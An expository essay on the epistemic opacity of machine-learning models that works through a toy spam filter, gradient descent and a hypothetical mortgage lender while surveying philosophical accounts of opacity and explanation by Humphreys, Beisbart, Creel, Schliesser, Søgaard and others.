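# The opacity of machine learning systems and whether their social effects can be explained

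## How a machine learning model is made and what there is to explain

Machine learning is the practice of having a computer work out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. The result is a model, a function that turns an input, such as the text of an email, into an output, such as the probability that the email is spam. People often call these models black boxes because nobody, including their makers, can fully follow how the larger ones get from input to output. Philosophers of computing use the term epistemic opacity, which means roughly that a person does not know all the steps that matter to justifying a result. Lenders, employers and public offices still act on the outputs, and some philosophers have argued that such systems can change a society in ways that no responsible person can explain. To judge that argument, we need to know how a model is made and be fairly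 exact about what we want explained.

### From examples to weights

A programmer could write a spam filter by hand, as a list of rules. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a similar rule for sorting reviews: if "love" appears without "don't" before it, count the review as positive. Such rules break when people start to write differently, and the list grows fast because words change one another's meaning. The more common method is supervised learning, which starts from examples that people have already labelled, here emails marked as spam or not spam. The designers choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a measure of how wrong its answers are. A procedure then changes the weights a little at a time to make the answers less wrong.

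A very small filter that looks for only two words illustrates the whole process. Every email starts with a score of −1, the word "free" adds 2, and the word "meeting" subtracts 1.5. The filter then puts the score z through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 and gives one half for a score of 0.

| Words in the email | Score | Probability of spam |
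|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 | 27% |
| "free" | 1 | 73% |
| "meeting" | −2.5 | 8% |
| both | −0.5 | 38% |

If the filter sends everything above 50% to the spam folder, only the email with "free" alone goes there. Anyone can read every step of this calculation. Each weight also has a plain meaning. The score is the logarithm of the odds that an email is spam, so "free" multiplies those odds by about 7.4 and "meeting" divides them by about 4.5, whatever else is in the email.

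Training sets these numbers, so nobody has to choose them. It starts with arbitrary weights (usually zeros in a model this simple) and goes through the labelled emails. For each email, the computer calculates the loss, a measure of error. The usual loss for this kind of model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the email with "free" alone was spam, the filter gave the correct label a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the email was legitimate, the filter gave the correct label only 27%, and the loss is 1.31.

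The computer then adjusts the weights by a method called gradient descent. For each weight, it works out whether the loss would rise or fall if the weight grew slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a hiker descending into a canyon by finding the steepest slope and walking down it. In the logistic model, the computer calculates the slope for each weight by subtracting the true label (1 for spam, 0 for not spam) from the predicted probability and multiplying the difference by the weight's input. For the spam email, the difference is 0.73 − 1, or −0.27. If the designers have set the step size at 0.1, the starting value and the weight for "free" each go up by 0.027. The weight for "meeting" doesn't change, because the word did not occur. The filter now gives the same email a 74% probability of being spam instead of 73%. Training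 repeats these steps over a great many emails until the loss stops falling.

Finally, the designers try the model on the test set, a batch of examples they kept out of training. According to Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, researchers accept a model that performs well on the test set and usually put it to use; otherwise they change settings such as the step size and train again. The procedure judges a model only by its results and never requires anyone to understand the weights. The two-word filter is easy to understand only because it is so small.

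### A hundred thousand weights

A neural network is made the same way, but with a bigger formula. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as a stack of logistic models. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, applies a simple curved function to the result, and passes it to the next layer. Suppose the spam filter now looks for 1,000 words and has one layer of 100 units between the words and the output. Each word connects to each unit, and each connection has a weight, which makes 100,000 weights. The constants and the weights from the units to the output add about 200 more numbers.

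In the two-word filter, the word "free" had a single weight, +2, which measured how much it counted. In the network, "free" has a hundred weights, one for each unit, and the units have no names. Nobody designed any unit to respond to sales talk or anything else; training set its weights to whatever values lowered the loss. The word "free" also no longer counts for a fixed amount, because the curve in each unit makes the word's effect depend on which other words are present.

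All the weights in this network are open to inspection, and a person with enough time could redo the calculation for one email on paper and get the same probability as the network. That person would still have nothing to tell the sender about why the email went to the spam folder. Among language models whose makers publish the number of weights, the largest have a trillion or more, about ten million times as many as this network. They too perform a sort of classification, assigning a probability to each possible next word.

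### One refusal, a pattern of refusals, a changed town

People who complain that "nobody can explain the algorithm" tend to mix several questions. We can separate them using an imaginary mortgage lender that trains a model on past loans, labelled by whether the borrower repaid, and refuses applicants whom the model scores below a cut-off.

A plumber applies for a loan, and the lender's model scores her below the cutoff. When she asks why, she is asking about a single output, the score that the model computed from her application using fixed weights.

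Some time later a journalist collects several thousand decisions and notices that the model turns down self-employed applicants far more often than employees on the same income. The journalist's question is about the model's general behaviour, and explaining the plumber's refusal may not answer it. Each refusal may depend on a different detail, such as a gap in earnings or a young business account, even though the refusals together fall more heavily on the self-employed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the related point that it is easier to explain a particular case than to explain completely how a model functions. Researchers' methods divide in much the same way. Some attribute a single output to parts of the input, while others trace the model's inner workings.

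After ten years, fewer self-employed families in the town own their homes, and more of them rent. If the lender's use of the model caused this, it is a social effect, which is a difference that the use of a system makes to people, groups or institutions, beyond the single output. The system is the model together with the software, people and rules through which the lender uses it, including the cut-off, the clerk who may overrule a score and the procedure for appeals.

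The weights hold no information about most of what produced the change in the town. If a second lender across the street accepted everyone the first one refused, home ownership would hardly change, even though the model and its outputs would be the same. If every lender in the region bought the model, the plumber would have nowhere else to go. The model is identical in both cases, so even someone who understood it perfectly could not tell them apart by studying it. It is much harder to settle whether someone could explain the change in the town while the model remains a black box, and the argument about inexplicable social effects depends on that question.

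### What counts as an explanation

Explaining can mean many things in ordinary English, such as defining a word or telling someone how to bake a pie. Philosophers of science have mostly focused on explanations of why something happens, and one influential proposal is that these answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the account of Bas van Fraassen, who used the example "Why is this conductor warped?" The right answer depends on whether the person asking wants to know why this conductor is warped while another one is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before.

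Research in psychology also supports this. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on a survey of more than 250 publications, largely from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first finding it lists is that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. For example, the spam filter gives the email with both words 38%. If someone asks why it gave 38% rather than 73%, the answer is that the email contains "meeting". If they ask why it gave 38% rather than 8%, the answer is that the email contains "free". Each answer is correct and complete for its own question but would be wrong for the other.

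A contrast does not by itself make an answer good. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's account puts no limit on what may count as relevant, so the position of the stars could "explain" the hour of someone's death. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules out the stars, but then what counts as relevant depends largely on what scientists happen to accept. Many philosophers have wanted a firmer connection between the answer and the outcome, and they usually propose a causal one. *Explaining Explanations in AI* takes its version from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which one explains why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

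Other answers describe a mechanism, meaning the processes and interactions that lead up to an event or make it up, such as the movements of two billiard balls up to their collision. Still others give a reason. In an example Miller borrows from Daniel Dennett, ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be, whereas planets are round because of physics and for no purpose. The lender's refusal of the plumber can be explained in all these ways. A low deposit may have caused it, a chain of calculations carried it out, and the managers had reasons for setting the cut-off where they did.

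None of this requires a complete list of steps. Miller found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the whole cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes from what may be an infinite number. An adult can tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang. So it may be possible to explain what a model does even though nobody can survey a trillion weights. One or two causes may be enough, if there is a way to find them and to know that they are the right ones.

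A good prediction is not necessarily an explanation, though for some time philosophers treated the two as nearly the same. In Carl Hempel's model of explanation, from the 1940s, we explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature and the circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected. The standard objection uses the example of a flagpole. We can derive the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this does seem to explain the shadow. We can derive the pole's height from the shadow in the same way, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

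Statisticians meet the same gap in practice. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction, which is the sum of three parts:

- the variance of the outcome itself, which no model can remove;
- the square of the bias, where bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the true relation;
- the variance of the estimate, or how much the fitted model would shift if one drew a different sample.

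A scientist testing a causal theory wants as little bias as possible. Someone who only wants good predictions cares about total error, and will accept some bias if it makes the estimate steadier. Shmueli shows that a model that misdescribes the causes can therefore predict better than the correct one.

The lender's model can predict missed payments from anything associated with them, whether or not it causes them. If the model relies heavily on postcodes, for example, this does not mean that living at a certain address makes anyone miss a payment. Many people there may have lost their jobs when the same factory closed. In that case the postcode does not explain the missed payments, but it may explain a refusal very well if the same application from another part of town would have been approved. Explaining a model's output is therefore different from explaining what it predicts, and a person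 can have either explanation without the other.

A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision good. As Miller notes, it need not explain how the decision came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which counts in its favour, but the government may have introduced it because certain ministers had money invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks that stood to gain. Reducing obesity would then be a good reason for the tax, but not the government's reason for introducing it.

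When nobody can read a model's workings, it is strongly tempting to justify its decision instead of giving the actual cause, especially when the aim is to win trust. Miller allows that an explainer with that aim may in some cases prefer a convincing story to the true cause. Suppose the plumber has large debts, which would worry any sensible lender, but the model refused her because of her postcode. A letter from the lender citing her debts would justify the refusal but give a false explanation of it. If she paid off the debts and applied again from the same address, she would still be refused.

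## What philosophers of computing mean by epistemic opacity

If the lender wants to tell the plumber the true cause of her refusal, somebody has to know how her application led to her score. Philosophers first discussed this kind of missing knowledge in connection with computer simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that approximates, step by step, how a mathematical model behaves, often because nobody can solve the model's equations exactly. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia, proposed the definitions of opacity that most later authors start from.

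### Humphreys's two definitions

Humphreys (2008) argued in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that simulations move human beings away from the centre of the search for knowledge. He was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that simulations posed hardly any new problems for philosophy. From Locke to Thomas Kuhn, philosophers had mostly assumed that people carry out science and hold the knowledge it produces. In more and more fields, a machine now does part of the work better than any person could, but people still have to decide whether to believe the result. Humphreys asked how humans can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, and he called this problem the anthropocentric predicament.

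Opacity is one of the issues he connected with the predicament. He defined a weaker and a stronger form:

- A process is epistemically opaque to X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".
- The same process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if, "given the nature of X", it is impossible for X to know all of them.

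X is a "cognitive agent", in practice usually a person. One unknown element is enough to make a process opaque to X. A process can be essentially opaque even if X could learn any single element, because X may still be unable to learn them all, just as a visitor to a large library can read any of the books but not every one.

Only the first definition mentions a time, so opacity in that sense can end if someone studies the process and comes to know all of it. Essential opacity lasts as long as X's nature stays the same.

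Humphreys uses "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, not logically contradictory. He writes that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand most simulations, and he largely dismisses the reply that people could in principle do the same work without computers. The obstacles he has in mind are that people calculate slowly and live short lives, which someone with unlimited time could overcome. It is also unclear whether the "nature" of X is that of humans in general or of one particular person. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, suggests that when philosophers call something opaque without saying to whom, we should think of a human being or a scientist with average abilities.

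"Epistemically relevant" is even vaguer. Roughly, an element is relevant if it matters to justifying the result, but Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

### A sum, a proof, a forecast and a refrigerator

To classify one email, the spam filter with 100,000 weights calculates little more than a long sum. A clerk who took ten seconds to do the multiplication and addition for each weight could finish it by hand in about seven working weeks. She could then look up any step in her notebook, but she couldn't hold 100,000 products in her mind at once. If knowing the steps means having them all in mind, then nearly every long calculation in history was essentially opaque to everyone, and the opacity of simulations is nothing new.

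Beisbart complains that Humphreys never says what sort of knowledge he means. X might need to know what each step does, what the inputs and outputs are, or whether the result is correct. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a more definite version, in which a process is opaque to X if X cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. The test is, in effect, whether X can check the steps by hand. The clerk can check the steps of her sum, so it is not opaque to her.

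A computation may be opaque to people who do only part of it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the human computers who produced Prony's giant mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each could do a small part without understanding the whole, while the mathematician in charge could, at least in principle, check every step.

No mathematician could do the same for Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring regions the same one. Appel and Haken needed a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations has a certain property. By Durán and Formanek's standard, the proof is essentially opaque. The philosopher Paul Teller held that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, using the computer as a tool. Whether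 the proof is opaque therefore depends on whether X is a person alone or a person with a machine, which the phrase "the nature of X" does not specify.

Humphreys attributes opacity to computations being both too fast and too complex to follow, and Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, gives the same two reasons for calling many AI applications opaque. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that speed doesn't matter. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet a programmer can examine the code and the logs afterwards. Slowing the machine down would not help with a proof that has thousands of cases, since checking them line by line could take longer than a lifetime. Creel seems right that the obstacle is the number of steps. But people attempt calculations this long only because machines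 are fast, and some results are useless if they arrive late.

Weather forecasting is an example. Humphreys remarks that a weather simulation that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction. Suppose a modest simulation divides the air into a million boxes, tracks ten quantities in each, and updates them all 1,000 times. A person working nonstop at ten seconds per update would need about 3,200 years to do all ten billion updates by hand. Ten thousand people sharing the work would still need about four months, which is too long for a forecast of tomorrow's weather.

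Even then, they would only have checked that the program calculated correctly. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that the program solves its equations well enough, from validation, which is checking that the equations describe the real system well enough. A cloud may be smaller than one of the boxes, so the modellers represent it with a simplified formula. That formula matters a great deal for predicting rain but is irrelevant to checking the arithmetic. So which elements are relevant depends on which result we want to justify.

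A refrigerator is opaque to an owner who has no idea how it works, but not to the person who repairs it. It is not *essentially* opaque to either of them, because the owner could take a course. Many complaints about black boxes come from people in the owner's position, so it is worth asking whether someone else understands the system.

### Knowing every step without understanding the result

The long sum is not opaque to the clerk by Durán and Formanek's standard. But she can't tell the sender why the email went to the spam folder, which is what people complain about when they talk about black boxes.

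Beisbart makes the point with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She knows that some variable exceeds 1 at one step, that it exceeded 0.8 at the step before, and that two other variables each exceeded 0.1. Despite this knowledge, she may lack understanding. She may not see the earlier values as the reason for the later one, and she may not be able to tell what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

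Beisbart also finds a dilemma in Humphreys's appeal to relevant elements. If we divide a simulation into large pieces, such as the state of the whole system at each moment, the pieces are clearly relevant, but a scientist may be able to know them all. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that they are all relevant. Durán and Formanek avoid the dilemma, since nobody can check the whole calculation by hand however we divide it. In Beisbart's view, though, they have merely restated the familiar problem of verification.

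His own proposal starts from the ordinary meaning of the word, in which an opaque thing resists our attempts to know and understand it. He calls one application of a method opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. He assumes that these scientists have set the method up, know its variables and model, and have just used it for the first time. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are.

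Beisbart illustrates this with HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know an explanation of sorts, namely that the model started from certain conditions and followed certain equations, which the program solved well enough. To *understand* the figure, she must also be able to say how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to be different for the rise to be 0.32 metres, which is extremely difficult.

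She could change the treatment of clouds and run the program again. Beisbart replies that this takes time and money, so understanding remains difficult. According to figures he cites, a low-resolution version took about four hours on one processor to simulate one month. At that rate, a run from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. This reply is much weaker for the spam filter, which can score an altered email in a fraction of a second. But 1,000 words can be present or absent in 2^1000 combinations, so trying out changes will never cover more than a tiny share of them.

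### Where opacity comes from and whether it has degrees

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some authors treat opacity as a property of AI systems and others as a feature of the situation people are in. Humphreys's second definition traces opacity to the nature of the person, and other accounts trace it to a lack of technical skill or a failure to follow good practice. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that these accounts leave out some opacity in simulations and machine learning that does not arise from anyone's limits and would not change if those limits did.

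Suppose a cosmic ray flips a single digit in a computer's memory during a run, and the machine keeps no record of it. Nobody could recover that step, however clever or long-lived, because the evidence is gone. The run is opaque by Humphreys's first definition, which applies whatever the reason for X's ignorance. It does not fit his second definition well, because essential opacity must result from X's nature, and here it results from a missing record. The opacity is therefore permanent but not essential, and the remedy for such cases is to keep better records rather than hire cleverer people.

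San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also argues that Humphreys's definitions allow for degrees of opacity, although they seem to call for a yes-or-no answer. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and it can become less opaque to someone who spends a month studying it. If the opacity is essential, that person cannot reduce it below a certain level.

San Pedro's example is a simple pendulum. If θ is its angle, L its length and g the strength of gravity, it obeys

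d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

This equation has no solution in everyday functions such as sines and cosines, so a computer usually works through it in small steps. For small swings, however, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation that a student can solve on paper:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the angle from which someone releases the pendulum. According to San Pedro, expert knowledge has here turned an opaque process into a transparent one.

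Arguably, the simplification only replaces one process with another that answers an easier question. At 10 degrees, θ is about 0.5% larger than its sine, but at 60 degrees it is about 21% larger, and the formula is no longer accurate. San Pedro considers the objection that the new process is not a computer simulation at all, and replies that choosing and simplifying the model are part of simulating. He allows that the expert's knowledge may also be opaque, in which case the opacity has only moved. Still, the example shows that people can sometimes reduce opacity by changing the method, even if they cannot improve their own abilities. Humphreys would agree on this point, since he accepts that an exact solution to a simulation's equations would remove the opacity.

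### Three ways for one program to be transparent

Creel discusses programs that puzzle even the skilled people who build and use them, and sets aside secrecy and the ignorance of outsiders. She distinguishes three things these skilled people may know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

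The two-word spam filter can illustrate all three. Everyone in the office knows how it scores the words "free" and "meeting", so it is functionally transparent. Suppose the programmer used a ready-made function to search for the words, without realising that it ignores words in capitals. An email containing "FREE" gets 27% instead of 73%, and nobody can see why from the rule. The program is structurally opaque to the office until someone reads the documentation for that function. Even after they fix it, an overloaded server might cut off every email after the first line one afternoon. They would need to know about that afternoon's run to discover this, because it would not show in the rule or the code.

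Structural errors occur in serious science. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomical project, calculated the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors when they compared the results. Creel reports that cosmologists had not known about these errors, although they knew what the packages were supposed to calculate.

Conversely, a programmer can read the larger spam filter's code and trace how each unit responds to an email, but cannot state the rule that the trained network applies to emails in general. Creel similarly argues that, at least for smaller neural networks, we may know how the code works and still lack functional transparency. She criticises Humphreys for assuming that a person who can break a process into acceptable steps will thereby grasp the algorithm.

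### The person responsible and the deadline

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, uses the term "Humphreys opacity" for cases in which nobody can make the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output surveyable "in a timely manner to the decision-maker or responsible agent". He regards this as one kind of epistemic opacity. It narrows Humphreys's idea from any person at any moment to the person who has to answer for the result and the time that person has.

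A reader of Schliesser's post asked whether the term applied to refrigerators too, since he did not know how his own worked. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, because opacity is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader thought the test was whether the relevant experts could trace the causes of a failure, and that the owner's ignorance was irrelevant. These two tests can give different results. For example, a nurse might find that a refrigerator full of vaccines has behaved oddly overnight and have to decide within the hour whether to use them, while a repairer could work out what happened by Thursday. The refrigerator would be quite opaque to the nurse but hardly opaque by the second reader's test, since an expert could trace the cause.

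In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), Schliesser also treats the ignorance as largely practical, and says one could describe it as a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of surveying the steps. He allows that opacity may sometimes have a deeper source. An opaque process can also be social or natural, with no computer involved, and human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense.

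As a result, an institution can make a process more or less opaque without changing the model. The clerk's seven-week calculation comes too late for a mail administrator who must answer a complaint by Friday, but the same steps are surveyable if a court allows a year. The lender could likewise reduce opacity by giving responsibility for refusals to someone with more training. This makes the definition useful to anyone who designs procedures, but also easy to abuse, because a firm could reduce opacity on paper by extending its deadlines. It is also unclear how to apply the definition if nobody is responsible.

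A smaller problem is that the word "desirable", taken literally, would exclude a wrongful refusal or a failed forecast, even though Schliesser applies the idea to systems that go wrong. It seems better to drop the word, so that the definition covers any output someone has to answer for.

### Choosing a definition

Humphreys's definition, in Durán and Formanek's version, concerns whether somebody can check the steps of a computation. It fits well when an auditor wants to know whether the plumber's score follows correctly from her application and the model's weights. The plumber wants to know why the lender refused her and what would have changed the decision. The lender could check all the arithmetic and still be unable to tell her, so Beisbart's account, which emphasizes understanding, suits her question better. If she suspects that someone typed in the wrong income, she needs what Creel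 calls run transparency.

The journalist who asks why the model rejects so many self-employed people wants functional transparency, or at least wants to know the part of the rule that affects them. A log of one applicant's run would help little.

Schliesser's version is the most helpful for the fall in home ownership, because he expressly includes social processes and asks who has to answer for them, and by when. A housing minister who cannot follow thousands of loan decisions in time certainly faces opacity in Schliesser's sense, but may still be able to explain the fall. If one main cause is enough for an explanation, a comparison with similar towns where no lender used the model might identify it without anyone examining the model's weights.

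## What makes learned models hard to understand

Comparing towns may show the minister why home ownership fell, but explaining the plumber's score requires understanding the model. In 2016 the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three obstacles that people tend to run together when they call an algorithm opaque. Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, lists them as secrecy by firms or states, a lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning optimises a great many numbers at once and how people reason and find meaning.

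If a lender keeps its model as a trade secret, a court can order it to show the files to an auditor. Someone who can't read code can take a course or bring a friend who can. Burrell used two examples, recognizing handwritten digits and filtering spam, to show that the mismatch between how learned models work and how people reason would still remain.

Burrell pointed out that a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits does not divide the job into steps that a person would choose, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed oval. It receives a list of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. If the scan measures 20 pixels by 20, each unit in the next layer has 400 weights. Even if the owner published all the weights and everyone knew linear algebra, readers would still see only 400 positive and negative numbers per unit.

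People recognise spam by its genre. Anyone who has heard of the scam in which a stranger needs help getting a fortune out of Nigeria can spot it within a sentence or two. A simple spam filter ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word, and even a word as ordinary as "our" may count heavily. Each weight is easy to read on its own, but there are thousands of them, and their sum doesn't resemble a person's reason for deleting the email.

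### Size and four other suspects

According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who develop explanation methods hold a "received view", which treats opacity as intrinsic to machine learning systems. This view attributes opacity to the systems' complexity and "sub-symbolic" form, meaning roughly that the numbers inside them do not stand for anything we have words for. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) tests a longer list of possible causes one at a time. He starts with a small model that anyone can follow, such as a short chain of if-then rules, and adds one property of neural networks. He then asks whether an expert inspecting the model could still explain why it gives its outputs and, separately, how the training data produced the model.

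| Property added | Example | Can the expert follow the outputs? | Can the expert follow the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large size | a review in which thousands of words count for or against the film | no | yes |
| Continuous values | a rule about a person's height and age | yes | yes |
| Nonlinearity | a rule that accepts red cylinders and blue boxes but rejects red boxes and blue cylinders | yes | yes |
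| Parts with no assigned meaning | a step that multiplies volume by density and passes on the result | yes | yes |
| Training in batches whose order matters | a model with two weights and millions of training examples | yes | no |

Size alone is enough to obscure the reasons for a model's output, and order-dependent training is enough to obscure how its weights came about. Søgaard hypothesizes that experts can follow the outputs of any small model, though he admits he has no proof that size is the only obstacle.

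Testing properties one at a time could miss some that make a model hard to understand only in combination. Søgaard replies that small online random forests, collections of if-then trees, also train in batches and have parts with no assigned meaning, yet people can follow them. That example doesn't settle how nonlinearity affects a large model. A filter that adds up the separate effects of 1,000 words has 1,000 effects to learn. If every pair of words could also have its own effect, there would be another 499,500. One can count these pair effects as part of a model's size, but then two models with the same number of weights may differ enormously in how much a person has to take in.

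If size is the main obstacle, simplifying a network without making it smaller will not help much. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 95% of the weights with only a small loss of performance, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000.

### What the units stand for

Humphreys, whose general definition of opacity concerns the steps of a process, later introduced a separate term, representational opacity, for the difficulty of saying what the inside of a network represents. Ratti (2026) explains the idea in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Most parts of a traditional scientific model each stand for one thing, as L stands for the length of a pendulum. Humphreys describes the representations in a neural network as implicit and distributed. They are implicit because researchers have to infer what they refer to, often without any known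 method. They are distributed because many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps represent many features.

Suppose two units in the spam filter, A and B, respond to sales talk and to urgency. Sales talk raises both by 1, while urgency raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. Someone who watches only A can't tell which of the two an email contains. But A plus B gives twice the amount of sales talk, and A minus B gives twice the urgency, so a person who knows how to combine the units can recover a distributed feature. With a hundred units, no one is given the right combinations, and the features may not resemble familiar concepts such as sales talk.

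In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who prepares brain scans for a model might measure the thickness of the cortex, which colleagues understand and can check. A network that instead builds its own features from the pixels may arrive at quantities that mean nothing to a psychiatrist. Humphreys and Alvarado asked whether some of these quantities will always be unknowable, but they did not show that any will.

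Ratti thinks Humphreys overstates this problem. A biologist can't learn the mechanism of a cancer from a large opaque model, but one who only wants to sort tumours into types can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data and the measure of success, so much of the system remains under human control. Both points are fair, but they concern scientists' control over their work. A lender could confirm that its model sorts applicants well by checking scores against repayments, and still be unable to explain its decision to a particular applicant.

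Søgaard reports that another philosopher of science, Florian Boge, distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. A complete account of how a network learned would not necessarily show what it had learned. The lender could log every weight after every step of training and still not realise that its model had, in effect, learned to pick out people who used to work at the closed factory. Boge also regards what-opacity as unique to deep neural networks, which have several layers between input and output. Søgaard doubts this, because people make much the same complaint about other learning methods.

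What-opacity may matter most when a model works well. A network has a Clever Hans problem when it relies on a quirk of its data that doesn't hold elsewhere. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) imagines the reverse case, where a network also succeeds on new data because it responds to a real feature that no human yet has a concept for.

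AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, lends the idea some support. In a 2020 contest, its second version matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements in two-thirds of the test cases. Earlier that year, a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit had said that AlphaFold improved prediction without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. This gap between prediction and understanding could exist because AlphaFold uses a feature we have no concept for, or because it combines a very large number of familiar features.

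### Who lacks the knowledge, and whether they could get it

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three types of opacity by who doesn't know the reason for a decision. Under shallow opacity, a rejected loan applicant doesn't know why the lender refused her, but the lender knows or could find out. This is a matter of power, since the lender could choose to explain the decision. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll regards opacity in general as a choice. Under standard opacity, which is what people usually mean by a black box, the lender's own experts don't know either. Under deep opacity, even the best experts could not possibly know.

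Müller's examples of deep opacity concern what a body of data might reveal, rather than how a black-box model works. Suppose the lender deletes the names from its loan records and publishes the rest. One row describes a 41-year-old plumber in a village with only one plumber, so anyone with a local directory can work out who she is. The lender may think of this and delete the village, but it can't foresee every dataset that someone might combine with the records, or every method that someone might invent for analysing them. So it can't honestly promise anonymity, and its customers can't give properly informed consent. This would be true even if the lender's model had only two weights and everybody understood it.

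Müller also describes a remedy, which suggests that deep opacity is easier to prevent than to remove. A researcher who wants to know how many people have missed a payment can have each of them toss a coin in private, answer truthfully on heads, and say yes or no at random on tails. If 30% have missed a payment, about 40% will say yes, made up of 15% who got heads and answered truthfully and 25% who got tails and said yes at random. The researcher can work back from 40% to 30%. But one person's yes is very weak evidence that they missed a payment, and no later advance in data analysis will change that, because nobody recorded the true answers.

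### Why training is hard to follow

Learning opacity means that people do not understand how training produced a model's weights, even with full access to the process. It is distinct from the opacity of the finished model. Søgaard points out that a network's random starting weights could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, equal the weights that another network reached after long training. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one had not been trained on any data.

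Stein and Raidl compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study. They look at three features the two share: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to outside conditions, which for a network means the training data.

Biologists use the rule xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ) as a simple model of how a population changes from one generation to the next. After ten generations, x is about 0.53 if it started at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it started at 0.52. In neural networks, the exact starting weights matter less than the method for drawing them at random. Stein and Raidl cite experiments by Kaiming He and colleagues (2015) in which a network learned a task with one method but not with another that differed in a single setting. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio (2010) found that the choice of method could change the error on the test set by up to 12%.

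One cause is saturation. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, with a slope of 0.25 at a score of 0 but only about 0.000045 at a score of 10. Gradient descent multiplies by this slope when it adjusts the weights that lead into a unit between the input and the output. If the starting weights push the unit's score to 10, those weights will change more than 5,000 times as slowly as they would at a score of 0, other things being equal.

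Sensitivity to starting conditions is a problem for weather forecasters because they can't measure today's air exactly. Network researchers know every starting weight, but Stein and Raidl say they lack pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate roughly what will happen without doing the whole calculation and to bring about the behaviour they want. Researchers often have to guess a recipe and try it, though they have become better at guessing. The experiments of 2010 and 2015 were partly a search for better recipes, and both produced ones that programmers still use.

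Feedback comes from gradient descent itself. The rule for changing a weight wᵢ is

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε · ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where ε is the step size, L is the loss, and ∂L/∂wᵢ is the slope of the loss for that weight. This slope can depend on the current values of all the other weights, so every change affects the changes that follow. Consider a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs their product, when the right answer is 1. If the loss is (1 − ab)², the slope for a is −2b(1 − ab), which contains b, and the slope for b is −2a(1 − ab), which contains a. With small steps, a start at 0.5 and 0.5 leads to 1 and 1. A start at 2 and 0.1 leads to about 2.06 and 0.49. The two models end up giving the same answer with quite different weights.

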